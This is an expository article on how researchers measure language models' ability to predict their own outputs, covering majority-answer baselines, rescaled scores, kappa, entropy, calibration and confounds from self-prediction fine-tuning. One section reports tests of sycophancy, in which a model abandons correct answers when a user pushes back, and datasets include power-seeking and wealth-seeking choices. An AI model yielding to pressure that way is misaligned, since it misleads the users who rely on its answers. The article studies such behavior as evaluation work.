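# Baselines and confounds in measuring how well language models predict their own behavior

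## How a model's prediction of its own behavior is tested and scored

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, takes in a text called the prompt and produces a continuation piece by piece. In self-prediction, the model forecasts its own continuation, or some feature of it. A researcher describes a prompt to the model as a hypothetical, records its prediction, and then gives it the actual prompt. The researcher can check the prediction against the actual output, whereas most questions about what goes on inside a model have no known correct answer to check against.

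Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that behavioral tests cover only a small part of the situations a deployed model may meet. A developer may therefore want to ask the model how it would act in the rest. Whether to trust the answer depends on how accurate such answers are in situations where someone can check them. An accuracy figure alone is not enough to decide this, because much of any model's behavior is easy to guess.

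*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of the task. It was released as a preprint in October 2024 and published the following year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The models it tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1 70B from Meta) are now old and its results are out of date, but researchers still copy its design or argue against it.

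### One item from start to finish

One of the study's test sets includes the question "What's the next animal? Fish, Dog, Panda." The researchers give the model this question unchanged, as the object-level prompt. The model's output, for example "Lion", is its object-level behavior.

"Lion" can serve as an answer key only if the model produces it reliably, which depends partly on a setting called temperature. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software running it picks a token. At temperature 1, the software draws at random in proportion to those probabilities. Lower temperatures favor the most likely tokens more strongly, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the top one, so the same prompt gives essentially the same output each time. Binder and colleagues measured object-level behavior at temperature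 0.

Researchers then extract a property of the model's answer, "Lion", in this case its second character, "i". In a separate context that doesn't include the first exchange, they ask the model what the second character of its response would be if it were asked for the next animal after fish, dog and panda. The prediction is correct if the model answers "i", and any other letter or a refusal counts as an error. The model's accuracy is the share of items it predicts correctly. This experiment is harder to run on people because they remember what they said they would do.

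The question asks for the second character rather than the animal because a model can correctly answer "what would your output be given this prompt?" without predicting anything. It can ignore the hypothetical and simply answer the prompt inside it. Asking for a property prevents this, since the model must give an answer ("i") that differs from what it would have output ("Lion").

Binder and colleagues did not allow chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, because the model could then write "Lion" and read off the second letter. Without it, the model has to choose the animal and find the letter in a single forward pass, one run of the computation that produces the next token. They speculate that successful models simulate the output internally and then work out a property of it, but their experiments measure how well the prediction works and do not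 establish the mechanism.

### Datasets, properties and training

The study used twelve datasets, six for training and six for testing only.

| Training | Testing only |
|---|---|
| Complete a sentence from Wikipedia | Complete a sentence from a story |
| Name the next country in a sequence | Name the next animal in a sequence |
| Name the next color in a sequence | Give the next word in a sequence of English words |
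| Choose between options, one of them wealth-seeking | Choose between short-term gain and long-term consequences |
| Choose between options, one of them power-seeking | Choose between saving oneself and helping others |
| ARC (multiple-choice science questions) | MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) |

The properties come in six kinds. Two concern position: the first, second or third character of the output, and the first, second or third word. Three have only two possible answers whatever the prompt, namely whether the output starts with a vowel, whether a numerical output is even or odd, and whether the chosen option falls within a given set (say, A or C). The last kind, which the study labels "ethical stance", is whether the choice matches a description such as "the more wealth-seeking option". That is also a yes-or-no question. (The even-or-odd property needs number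 sequences, which appear among the paper's examples though not in its list of twelve datasets.)

Binder and colleagues selected these six kinds after earlier experiments that also included properties depending on a longer stretch of output: the name of the main character in a story the model would write, the length of an explanation, and whether a film review would be favorable. Most models could not beat a constant guess on these longer-output properties, and the researchers left them out of the evaluation because a property no model can predict is useless for comparing models. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the headline accuracy describes short outputs and features that mostly show up in the first few tokens.

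Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. To build the examples, the researchers ran each model on the training datasets and recorded its outputs. For instance, a model might output "Togo" when asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. The training example pairs the hypothetical question about the second character of the response with the correct answer, "o", and does not include the word "Togo". The researchers trained each model on about 30,000 such examples, using a single pass to limit memorization.

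Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) keep six datasets out of training so that they can test a model on behavior its training data doesn't reveal, such as which animal it would name after a fish, a dog and a panda. The preprint states that the properties a model predicts are the same in training and testing. For example, a model may be trained to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions and then be asked for the second character of the animal it would name.

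On the held-out datasets, GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% before this training to 49.4% after it. Llama 70B's rose from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%. The preprint and the conference version give the same figures for GPT-4o. An appendix chart in the conference version shows a rise from 33.7% to 51.9%, but it covers only a selection of representative properties, so the first pair is the better one to quote.

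The 49.4% figure is less informative than it seems because it averages over questions of very different difficulty. In the appendix chart, GPT-4o's accuracy on the second character rises with training from 19.0% to 49.8%, a large gain on a question with many possible answers. Its accuracy on whether its choice falls within a given set of options rises from 77.5% to 92.3%, but random guessing would get about half of these right. Its accuracy on the third word of the output rises only from 7.4% to 8.8%. Before training, the models scored about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer, so their initial scores are not evidence of much self-knowledge.

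### What the model has to predict

The animal question has one right answer. Other experiments in the same study and in other studies test the model on predicting something different, and the results are not interchangeable.

**A single answer.** This group includes the second-character question and a task from *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) that asks the model for the K-th word of its coming output, with K from 1 to 10. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) ask the model to predict, yes or no, whether a certain edit to the prompt would change its answer. They determine the correct response by sampling several outputs for each version of the prompt and checking whether the most common answer differs. In one example, a misleading sentence added to a grade-school arithmetic problem with the answer 623 led GPT-5.5 to answer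 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro to do so in all ten. Both models had predicted that their answer would stay the same.

At temperature 1 the same prompt can give different outputs, and a model can be tested on how well it predicts their distribution. If a model asked for an animal outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a perfect forecast of the second character puts 70% on "a" and 30% on "e". Binder and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 prompts with 20 samples each. They grouped the possible answers by how often the model gave them and averaged the gap between forecast and actual frequency. For Llama 70B on the second character of animals, self-prediction training cut the average gap from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7. Their surprise at this result was somewhat justified, because the training examples came from temperature 0 and held no information about how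 likely the other answers were.

Zeng and colleagues have a simpler variant in which the model forecasts how often one feature will appear. They asked Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, for the probability that its code for a small parsing problem would call any of a list of built-in functions. The model, which wrote out some brief reasoning first, took the built-in function max() to be the idiomatic choice and answered 0.92. In five samples it used such a function once. The score is one minus the squared error:

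$$1-(0.92-0.20)^2 \approx 0.48$$

Five samples give only a rough estimate of a model's true rate. A model with a true rate of 0.4 would also produce exactly one hit in five about a quarter of the time. The forecast of 0.92 is badly off either way. Naphade and colleagues use ethical dilemmas with two options. They average the model's choice probabilities over ten runs with chain of thought, ask the model to predict, without chain of thought, what it will eventually choose, and measure the distance between the two distributions.

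Some tests ask a model to predict how often it behaves a certain way across many situations, rather than how it will respond to a particular prompt. One of the nine evaluations in Blandfort and Pawar tests sycophancy, the habit of giving way to the user. For each academic subject in MMLU, they measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, and they ask the model to predict that rate. The main score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured rates across all subjects, which is 1 when the points fall on a rising straight line and 0 when the rates have no linear relation. Llama 3.3 70B, asked from a description alone, predicted 0% for every subject. The correlation is undefined when all the predictions are the same, and the scoring rule counts it as zero.

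A model that predicts every rate 30 points too low still gets a perfect correlation of 1, so Blandfort and Pawar also report the average size of the error and its direction. Because the measured rates are noisy, they estimate a noise ceiling for each model and evaluation, which is the correlation a perfect predictor could reach given that noise.

Success at predicting one target may not carry over to another because a single forward pass doesn't contain the information needed for every target. The second character of an answer depends on something the model computes in the forward pass that begins the answer, so training can teach the model to report it, whereas no single forward pass contains a rate across hundreds of situations. This is an interpretation, but it fits the results of fine-tuning four models, where training on single prompts improved predictions about single prompts but not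 predictions of rates.

### Three claims, three baselines

A reader could take a high score on one of these tests to show that the model predicts its own behavior, that its prediction is specific to this model, or that the prediction rests on privileged access, meaning information about itself that the model can use but an outside observer with the same records cannot. Each claim is stronger than the one before it and needs its own comparison.

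A model can be said to predict its own behavior if its predictions beat a rule that ignores the prompt. This rule always gives the most common answer for questions with discrete answers and the average for rates. Zeng and colleagues deliberately claim no more than this. They count a self-report as a success whenever it agrees with what the model does, whether the model consulted its own internal states, picked up a hint from the wording of the question, or relied on what it has learned about language models in general.

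*The prediction is specific to this model.* Binder and colleagues use the fact that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 as one example to explain their definition of introspection. A model that predicts this digit for its own output will be right, but the same prediction would be right for almost any other model. To show specificity, a study needs a population baseline, which is a prediction based on other models' behavior, other models' answers about themselves, or answers to the same question about AI models in general. If that baseline does as well as the model's own answer, the score is evidence only of knowledge about AI models in general.

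*The prediction rests on privileged access.* "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is true of only one model, so it passes the test of specificity. But the model probably learned this from its fine-tuning data or its prompt, and anyone who had read those could identify the model too. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example of privileged access, since a person knows that they are hungry without watching their own behavior. The baseline for this claim is cross-prediction, in which a second model gets the same records and tries to predict the first. Binder and colleagues include this comparison in their definition of introspection, under which a model knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not.

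Comparison with other models can also test apparent self-knowledge outside self-prediction. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a language model could identify its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence, which seems to require reading an internal setting. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) put the same question to other models, which saw only the prompt and the sentence. According to the summary in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, they did just as well because the sentence's wording revealed the temperature.

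The inference is weaker when the outside model does worse, because some other observer might have succeeded. Binder and colleagues concede in a footnote that one model's failure to predict a fact does not prove that the fact cannot be derived from the data. Even a solid advantage in self-prediction would not establish the mechanism behind it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modeling themselves than at modeling others and attributes this to privileged access to their own learned abstractions, but denies that such results demonstrate explicit awareness of their own processing.

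## Guessing the most common answer

The minimum standard for self-prediction is the majority-answer baseline, the accuracy of a rule that ignores the prompt and always gives the most common correct answer. Binder and colleagues use the example of a model that continues number sequences and outputs an even number 80% of the time. Someone who always answers "even" to hypothetical questions about this model will be right 80% of the time. The study counts self-prediction as a failure unless it beats this baseline.

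The majority-answer baseline is usually higher than chance, the score expected from picking answers at random. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Laine and colleagues asked models which of two decision rules they would use in a scenario where either could apply, and every model scored only slightly above chance. If a model used one of the rules in 60% of scenarios, always naming that rule would score 60%, well above a result just over 50%.

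The constant guess has an advantage over the model because researchers choose it by looking at the test results, which the model has never seen. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, choose the best constant answer from the same outputs they use to score predictions. In a small test this makes the baseline slightly too high. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often in the long run. In a sample of 25 prompts, one of them will come out ahead by luck, with an average share of about 58%. A model that scores 55% on such a sample hasn't necessarily done worse than guessing.

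### Measuring the gain over the baseline

Accuracies on different questions become easier to compare when each is expressed as a share of the possible improvement over the baseline:

$$\text{rescaled score}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

A model that predicts "even" or "odd" with 82% accuracy against a baseline of 80% has a rescaled score of 0.02/0.20 = 0.10. A model that predicts a letter with 36% accuracy against a baseline of 20% has a score of 0.16/0.80 = 0.20. The second model scores higher, despite being wrong nearly two-thirds of the time, because it achieves a larger share of the possible improvement over its baseline. A score of 0 means the model does no better than always guessing the most common answer, and a negative score means it does worse.

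The rescaled score is unstable when the baseline is very high. With a baseline of 95%, one extra correct answer in a hundred raises the score by 0.20, so a few lucky answers can look like real skill.

Zeng and colleagues subtract the baseline but do not divide by the remaining distance. On their scale, which they call skill, the two models above would get 0.02 and 0.16. They describe the scale as running from −1 to 1 and remark that all 18 models they tested remain far from the top. The best, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged +0.147 over nine tasks. But a perfect model could not reach 1 either, because the constant guess already earns part of the score on most tasks:

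| Answer format | Tasks | Least the constant guess can score | Most a perfect model can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One of three options | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| A number from 0 to 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Free text | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The third row follows from the scoring rule, which is one minus the squared error. The constant guess here is the average of the true values, so its expected squared error is their variance, which never exceeds 0.25 for numbers between 0 and 1. The last column averages about 0.54 over the nine tasks, so DeepSeek-V3.1's +0.147 is at least a quarter of the available improvement, a larger share than a comparison with 1 would suggest.

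The two free-text tasks have the opposite effect. One asks the model to predict its full output, and the other asks it to write an edit to the prompt that would change its answer. Zeng and colleagues set the baseline for both at zero, which is generous because any sensible response to a prompt will resemble the model's actual response to some degree, and changing a number in an arithmetic problem will change the answer of almost any competent solver. In an appendix on open-weight models (those whose internal parameters anyone can download), they note that large positive contributions from these two tasks dominate the average. The average can therefore be positive even if there is little or no gain on the other seven tasks.

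Raw scores can mislead even more when a question can have several correct answers. One of the multiple-choice tasks shows the model three possible additions to a prompt and asks which is most likely to change its answer. Six frontier models averaged 0.92 on this task in one of the paper's checks. But Zeng and colleagues accept any option that ties for the largest effect, so if none of the additions changes the answer, all three tie and every reply is correct. The constant guess is also marked correct in these cases, so comparing the models against it removes most of the inflation.

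### A separate baseline for each type of question

A single baseline for a mixed set of questions can be far too low. Suppose a test has equal numbers of two types of question, and the correct answer is "yes" 90% of the time for the first type and "no" 90% of the time for the second. "Yes" and "no" are equally common over the whole test, so giving the same answer every time scores 50%. Answering "yes" to every question of the first type and "no" to every question of the second scores 90%. A model with 85% accuracy has a rescaled score of 0.70 against the 50% baseline and −0.50 against the 90% baseline.

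Binder and colleagues define their baseline as the most common response "for a particular type of question", which avoids the problem if the types are narrow enough. The second character of an animal name and the second character of a Wikipedia completion should count as different types, because the common letters differ. But if every prompt were its own type, the most common answer would be the correct one and no model could beat the baseline. A reasonable rule is that the baseline may use information from the task and the wording of the question (which dataset, which property, which kind of edit), but not from the content of the particular prompt.

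The baseline in Zeng and colleagues is too lenient by this standard. The formulas in their appendix use one constant per task, but each task mixes prompts from four sources. In the task on feature rates, the model may have to predict how often a math answer exceeds 200 words, how often its code contains a loop, or how often it attaches a safety warning. These rates can differ greatly, and a model can predict those differences without using any information about an individual prompt.

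Suppose a feature appears in 90% of outputs for the first type of question above and 10% for the second. Zeng and colleagues ranked models using one output per prompt, so each true value is 0 or 1. A constant forecast of 0.5 then scores 0.75. Forecasting 0.9 for every prompt of the first type and 0.1 for every prompt of the second scores 0.91 on average. That is a skill of +0.16, slightly more than the best model's average over all tasks, even though this forecast treats all prompts of the same type alike. Zeng and colleagues interpret positive skill as information about the specific example, but some of it may be information only about the type.

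### Kappa and entropy

Researchers sometimes correct for guessing with other statistics, and two of them look like substitutes for the majority-answer baseline. Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond what their frequencies alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the labels were unrelated. Suppose a model's outputs are even 80% of the time, and it predicts "even" 80% of the time. Unrelated labels would agree on "even" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and on "odd" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, or 68% in total. If predictions and outputs actually agree in 75% of cases, kappa is 0.07/0.32, or about 0.22. Kappa is positive although the predictions are less accurate than always guessing "even", which would be right 80% of the time. The rescaled score is −0.25.

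The counts show why the two scores disagree. Out of 200 outputs, 160 are even and 40 are odd. The model predicts "odd" 40 times and is right on 15 of those, or 37.5%. That is nearly twice the overall rate of odd numbers, so the predictions do carry information about individual prompts. But even when the model predicts "odd", the output is still more likely to be even, so always guessing "even" would be right more often. Kappa reflects the information in the predictions, while the rescaled score reflects that they are less accurate than a constant guess. Reporting only kappa can therefore make a predictor look useful when it isn't, and reporting only the comparison with the baseline can hide knowledge that the model has but uses badly.

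Answer entropy measures how widely a model's answers are spread. If answer $a$ has probability $p(a)$, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

Two sets of answers can have the same entropy but differ in how hard they are to guess. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0 bits, and a model that splits evenly between two answers has 1 bit. A model that gives three answers with probabilities of 0.773, 0.1135 and 0.1135 also has about 1 bit. Always guessing the most common answer scores 50% on the even split and 77.3% on the three-answer model.

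Entropy sets a lower limit on the baseline. If the entropy is $H$ bits, the most common answer has a probability of at least $2^{-H}$, so an entropy of 1 bit guarantees a baseline of at least 50%. The upper limit depends on the number of possible answers. With 26 letters to choose from, the baseline can be as high as about 89% at 1 bit of entropy. So when researchers compare a model before and after training, adjusting for a change in entropy doesn't guarantee that the baselines match.

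### The best score a perfect predictor can reach

A perfect predictor reaches 100% accuracy only if the model always gives the same output to the same prompt. The model in the earlier example, which answers "cat", "bear" or "bat", has "a" as the second character in 70% of its outputs and "e" in the rest. A predictor with these exact probabilities should always answer "a", and it will be right 70% of the time. No predictor can do better on this prompt unless it can predict the random draw.

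A predictor with equally accurate probabilities scores lower if it picks its guess at random according to them. If the model answers "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30% of the time, and the predictor guesses each at the same rate, the predictor is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes the general point that a model 70% sure of an answer is most accurate if it gives that answer every time, rather than 70% of the time.

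For a whole test, let $p_i(a)$ be the probability that the output to prompt $i$ has property value $a$, with $N$ prompts in total. The majority-answer baseline $b$ and the ceiling $c$ are

$$b=\max_a\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(a),\qquad c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\max_a p_i(a)$$

The baseline picks one answer for all prompts, whereas the ceiling picks the best answer for each. The distance between them is the most that knowledge of individual prompts can add to accuracy. Suppose the test also contains a second prompt, to which the model's output has "e" as its second character 80% of the time and "a" 20%. The best constant answer over both prompts is now "e", with an accuracy of 55%, and the ceiling is 75%. A model that scores 65% has closed 22% of the distance to 100%, but half the distance to the ceiling. When outputs vary at random, the second figure describes its knowledge better. (Correlations between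 predicted and measured rates have ceilings too, but researchers estimate those differently.)

Binder and colleagues measured behavior at temperature 0 to remove this variation, but some remained. In the comments under *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a forum summary of the study, one of the researchers noted that OpenAI's models can give different outputs to the same prompt even at temperature 0. The likely cause is that the servers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests affects which parts of a model handle each one. The team sampled repeatedly to compensate, but the researcher acknowledged that the variation still limits how accurate self-prediction can be. A reader asked them to measure this limit and show it on the charts, which would have been worth doing. The effect probably doesn't explain the modest scores, though, since Llama 70B, which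 ran on another company's servers, predicted itself about as accurately as GPT-4o after training.

The problem may be more serious in the ranking by Zeng and colleagues. They requested temperature 0 and took one output per prompt as the answer key, but for models that reason before answering, OpenAI's and Anthropic's services use temperature 1 regardless. The answer key for those models is then a single random draw. If a feature has a true probability of 0.3, the best possible forecast is 0.3, and its expected score is only 0.79. When Zeng and colleagues varied the temperature and the number of samples for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, its average skill hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but the larger reasoning models' answers may vary more or less than Llama's.

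### Which results clear the baseline

Of the models Binder and colleagues tested, only GPT-4o beat the constant guess on average before training, and only barely. Part of the shortfall comes from refusals, which count as errors and never occur with the constant guess. The untrained models refused to answer about half of the hypothetical questions.

After training, GPT-4o beat the baseline on some properties but not on others. The exception Binder and colleagues name is the third word of its output, where always guessing the most common word would have done at least as well. The first words of a response are available, or nearly available, when the model starts to answer. The third word depends on two words the model has not yet produced, so it is harder to predict in a single forward pass.

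The gain was larger when the researchers trained Llama 70B to predict whether it would change an answer after the user asked "Are you sure?" It reached 74.5%, clearly above the 50% baseline, for a rescaled score of 0.49. GPT-4o did slightly better after training on the same records of Llama's behavior, so Llama's success need not depend on information available only to Llama.

Binder and colleagues left some properties out of their main evaluation, among them the main character's name, the length of a text and the sentiment of a film review. Results on such properties can be hard to interpret, because a model may fail to beat the baseline either because it can't predict the property or because the constant guess is already nearly perfect. The length question looks like the second case. In the paper's example, the prompt asks for a short paragraph explaining photosynthesis, and the model must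 say whether its response would have 1 to 10 words, 11 to 20 words or more than 20. Almost any paragraph on photosynthesis has more than 20 words. If the other prompts were similar, even a model that could predict its own behavior perfectly would have had almost no room to improve on the constant guess. A main character's name has many possible values, so failure there is better evidence that the model couldn't predict what it would write, unless it gives most of its characters the same name.

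Leaving these properties out raises the average gain over the baseline, because each would have contributed roughly zero or less. For example, if six properties have an average rescaled score of 0.30 and three more score zero, the average over all nine is 0.20. Leaving them out could raise or lower average raw accuracy, because names that the model rarely gets right would have pulled it down and text lengths that it nearly always gets right would have pulled it up. A reader cannot tell from GPT-4o's 49.4% alone how much is due to the model's ability and how much to the choice of questions.

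Beating the baseline also doesn't show where the model got its information. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) labeled inputs using a quantity computed from a model's activations (the internal numbers it produces as it processes text), then showed the model labeled examples and asked it to label new inputs. They interpreted success as introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) repeated one version of the test with the labels reassigned at random, so that an input's meaning no longer predicted its label, and accuracy fell close to the majority-answer baseline. The model had apparently beaten the baseline in the original test by reading the inputs rather than by monitoring its own activations.

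### Forecasting a whole distribution

Some tests compare the full range of a model's outputs with the full range of its predictions. A model is calibrated, in the sense Binder and colleagues use, if it predicts each property value about as often as that value occurs in its outputs. They sampled both the actual outputs and the answers to hypothetical questions at temperature 1, then computed a score called mean absolute deviation in several steps:

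1. For each prompt, add up the probabilities of all outputs that share a property value. "Cat" and "bat" together give "a" a probability of 70%.
2. Sort these values into groups by their actual probability, so that rare ones fall in one group and common ones in another.
3. Within each group, average the actual probabilities and average the probabilities with which the model predicted the same values.
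4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages in each group, and average it over the groups.

Lower scores are better. Self-prediction training improved Llama 70B's score for predicting the second character of its own animal names from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's records, scored 21.3 on the same task, hardly better than Llama without training.

At temperature 1, a single model cannot be ideal on both this score and accuracy. On the cat, bear and bat prompt, a predictor that always says "a" has the best possible accuracy, 70%, but it overstates "a" by 30 points and understates "e" by 30, for a deviation of 30. A predictor that says "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30% has a deviation of zero but an accuracy of 58%.

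The equivalent of the constant guess is a predictor that ignores the prompt and gives the same distribution every time, and its score depends on how researchers group the cases. Calibration studies usually group them by forecast. A weather forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is then perfectly calibrated but uninformative about which days will be wet. Binder and colleagues group by actual probability instead. Suppose that for half the prompts the second character is "a" 90% of the time and "e" 10%, and for the other half the proportions are reversed. A predictor that always gives 50% to each has a deviation of zero if cases are grouped by forecast, because every forecast falls in the same group and the average is right. If cases are grouped by actual probability, the predictor is 40 points too high on the 10% values and 40 points too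 low on the 90% values, so its deviation is 40.

A constant forecast does badly on this score when behavior differs from prompt to prompt. If every prompt produced the same 70–30 split, though, a constant forecast of 70–30 would have a deviation of zero. Answers to animal sequences probably vary too much for a constant forecast to score that low, but the study compared only untrained, self-trained and cross-trained models, so this baseline's score is unknown. GPT-4o's 21.3 is indirect evidence that the baseline is well above 8.7, since a model trained on Llama's records should have learned at least which letters are common. This evidence isn't conclusive, because those records showed only Llama's temperature-0 answers and GPT-4o may not have learned the right frequencies from them.

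The score can also hide errors because it averages within groups before taking the difference. Suppose a model's outputs are "a" half the time and "e" half the time on every prompt, and it predicts "a" with certainty. Both letters have a true probability of 50%, so they fall in the same group. The forecasts of 100% and 0% average to 50%, so the deviation is zero, although each forecast is wrong by 50 points. A score of 8.7 therefore doesn't mean that Llama's forecasts for individual prompts were typically within 9 points of the truth. Sampling error, by contrast, increases the deviation. With 20 samples per prompt, the estimate of a true probability of 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, so some values land in the wrong group and even a perfect forecast would show some deviation.

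The improvement was also uneven across properties. For GPT-4o, training on its own behavior gave better calibration on several properties than cross-training did. For Llama 70B, the advantage was clear for the second character and the first word, but not for ethical stance or for whether its choice fell within a given set of options. In the discussion of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a reader noted that the trained GPT-4o's calibration curve was almost identical to the untrained model's for outputs with a probability of 40% or less. One of the researchers agreed that the calibration was imperfect, but found it notable that the models also tracked their second and third most likely answers, which had never appeared in their training data.

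Another reader offered an explanation that makes this less surprising. If a trained model answers a hypothetical question by going through its usual computation and reading off one letter, its predictions over many samples will match its outputs, even if it doesn't represent the probabilities "70% a, 30% e" anywhere. Similarly, someone can estimate how often a random number generator's outputs end in each digit by running it many times, without knowing how it works. On this account, low deviation is evidence that the prediction and the behavior share a process, but not that the model could state the odds if asked directly.

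## When training makes the model easier to predict

Fine-tuning a model to predict its own answers can also change those answers. Binder and colleagues noticed a small shift in their trained models. Such a shift makes accuracy before and after training hard to compare, because the model is predicting different behavior each time. If its answers have become less varied, they are easier to guess, and accuracy rises without any gain in self-knowledge. If its answers have moved away from those recorded in the training data, the model has learned to describe behavior it no longer shows, and researchers who score its predictions against the old answers will not notice.

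### Less varied answers

Suppose a model predicts the second character of its answers with 45% accuracy, and the most common character accounts for 40% of them. After training, its accuracy is 62%, but the most common character now accounts for 60%. Accuracy rises by 17 points, but the margin over the constant guess falls from 5 points to 2. The rescaled score also falls, from 0.05/0.60 ≈ 0.08 to 0.02/0.40 = 0.05.

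Self-prediction training may narrow the range of answers a model gives. According to *RAG Collapse* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models trained on their own outputs put more and more probability on fewer tokens. A finite sample misses some of the rarer answers, and a model fitted to that sample gives them even less often. Self-prediction training is a milder case, since the model trains on a single letter of its answer, such as the "o" in "Togo", and never on the full answer. But the letters come from temperature-0 outputs, which contain only the top answer to each prompt.

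Training can make a model's answers less varied across prompts or across repeated runs of one prompt, and the majority-answer baseline detects only the loss of variety across prompts. Suppose a model answers "a" 60% of the time and "e" 40% on half the prompts, and does the reverse on the other half. The best constant guess scores 50% and a perfect predictor scores 60%. If training raises the more common answer on each prompt to 90%, the constant guess still scores 50%, but a perfect predictor now scores 90%. Measuring behavior at temperature 0 removes most of this problem. At temperature 1, researchers need to recompute the noise ceiling (the perfect predictor's score) as well as the baseline.

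### Matching the test sets

In an appendix, Binder and colleagues correct for reduced variety by dropping some test items so that the model's behavior on the rest is equally varied before and after fine-tuning. They write in the text that they matched the entropy of the answers, but in the chart caption that they matched the majority-answer baseline.

Matching entropy does not guarantee equal baselines, so a constant guess may still score higher after training. Matching the baseline prevents this but does not control for how the remaining answers are spread. Suppose the most common letter makes up 40% of the answers in two sets, and the other 60% is split between two letters in the first set and among twenty in the second. A constant guess scores 40% on either set. A predictor that can tell only whether the answer is the most common letter, and otherwise guesses among the rest, scores 70%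 on the first set and 43% on the second. Matching the baseline is the right choice for testing whether a gain exceeds what a constant guess would achieve.

In the invented case above, suppose the trained model's answers have "a" as their second character on 600 of 1,000 test prompts. The model predicts "a" nearly every time and is right on 580 of those 600 prompts and 40 of the other 400, which gives the 62% accuracy. To correct for the change in how common "a" is, the researchers bring its share back to 40% by keeping all 400 of the other prompts and a random 267 of the 600. On this smaller set, the model's expected accuracy is about 45%, the same as before training.

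In their main text, Binder and colleagues cite this check against the objection that self-prediction training simply makes models more predictable. But the chart compares GPT-4o after self-prediction training with a version that they then retrained on another model's answers, so it doesn't address GPT-4o's earlier rise from 32.6% to 49.4%. Assessing that rise requires comparing each accuracy with its own baseline, and another appendix chart marks separate baselines for the untrained and trained models. The comparison between self-prediction and cross-prediction is less affected by this problem, because both involve predicting the same trained model, and less varied behavior makes both tasks easier.

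### Retraining GPT-4o on Claude's answers

The later experiment tests whether a model's predictions change with its behavior. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had already trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary prompts, none of which were hypothetical questions. They then asked the retrained model hypothetical questions about new prompts and compared each prediction with its behavior before and after the retraining. For example, the model might have continued a list of countries with "Somalia" before the retraining and with "China" after it. If a question asks for the second letter of its continuation, "h" matches the new behavior and "o" matches the old.

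The comparison included only prompts on which the model's behavior had changed. On these, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. At least 43% matched neither. Results were similar for GPT-4 and weak for GPT-3.5.

Always guessing the same letter could produce this gap of 13.7 points. Random guessing would not, because random guesses match old and new answers equally often. Suppose "a" is the second character of 20 answers out of 100 before the retraining, and of those 20 plus another 20 afterwards. On 40 other prompts, the model switches between letters other than "a". Someone who always answers "a" then matches the new behavior on 20 of the 60 changed prompts (33%) and the old behavior on none. Counting only changed prompts widens the gap, because it removes every case in which "a" was also the old answer.

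After Binder and colleagues matched the baselines, the model's predictions still fit its new behavior better than its old behavior. This makes it less likely that the model was simply guessing the most common answer every time, but doesn't rule it out, because the most common answer can change while its share stays the same. If "o" made up 30% of the old answers and "a" makes up 30% of the new ones, the baselines match, but always answering "a" still scores far better against the new behavior. The model could have learned the new most common answer from Claude's 1,000 answers without using any information about itself.

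Another simple strategy is to guess what Claude would say. The retraining presumably made GPT-4o somewhat more like Claude, so these guesses would tend to match its new behavior more often than its old behavior. Binder and colleagues reply that another model trained on the same data would be unlikely to shift in the same way on unseen prompts. That is plausible, but training a second model on both sets of records would have tested it directly.

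The effect also depends on light retraining, because models retrained on more than 1,000 samples began to lose the ability to predict themselves. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would reduce this loss, but the researchers left them out to keep the setup simple. The 13.7-point gap is good evidence that the predictions did not stay fixed on the old behavior. It is less certain that they followed the change prompt by prompt, because the constant guess's score against both sets of answers is missing.

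### Training on rates

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of how often each one answers "yes". A training example shows several questions of one kind and asks how many of 100 such questions the model would answer "yes" to. The correct answer is the model's measured rate, such as 83.

For the test, the researchers measured how much more often a model endorses a behavior when endorsing it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". Overall yes-rates are similar across models, but these gaps barely correlate between models, so knowing about AI models in general helps little in predicting them. The table gives the correlations between predicted and measured gaps in 40 categories of question that the researchers kept out of training. The first column of numbers gives the average amount by which training changed the gap itself, and the models are listed in that order.

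| Model | Change in behavior | Untrained model, own behavior | Trained model, old behavior | Trained model, new behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.269 | 0.463 | 0.736 | 0.934 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.117 | 0.762 | 0.949 | 0.851 |
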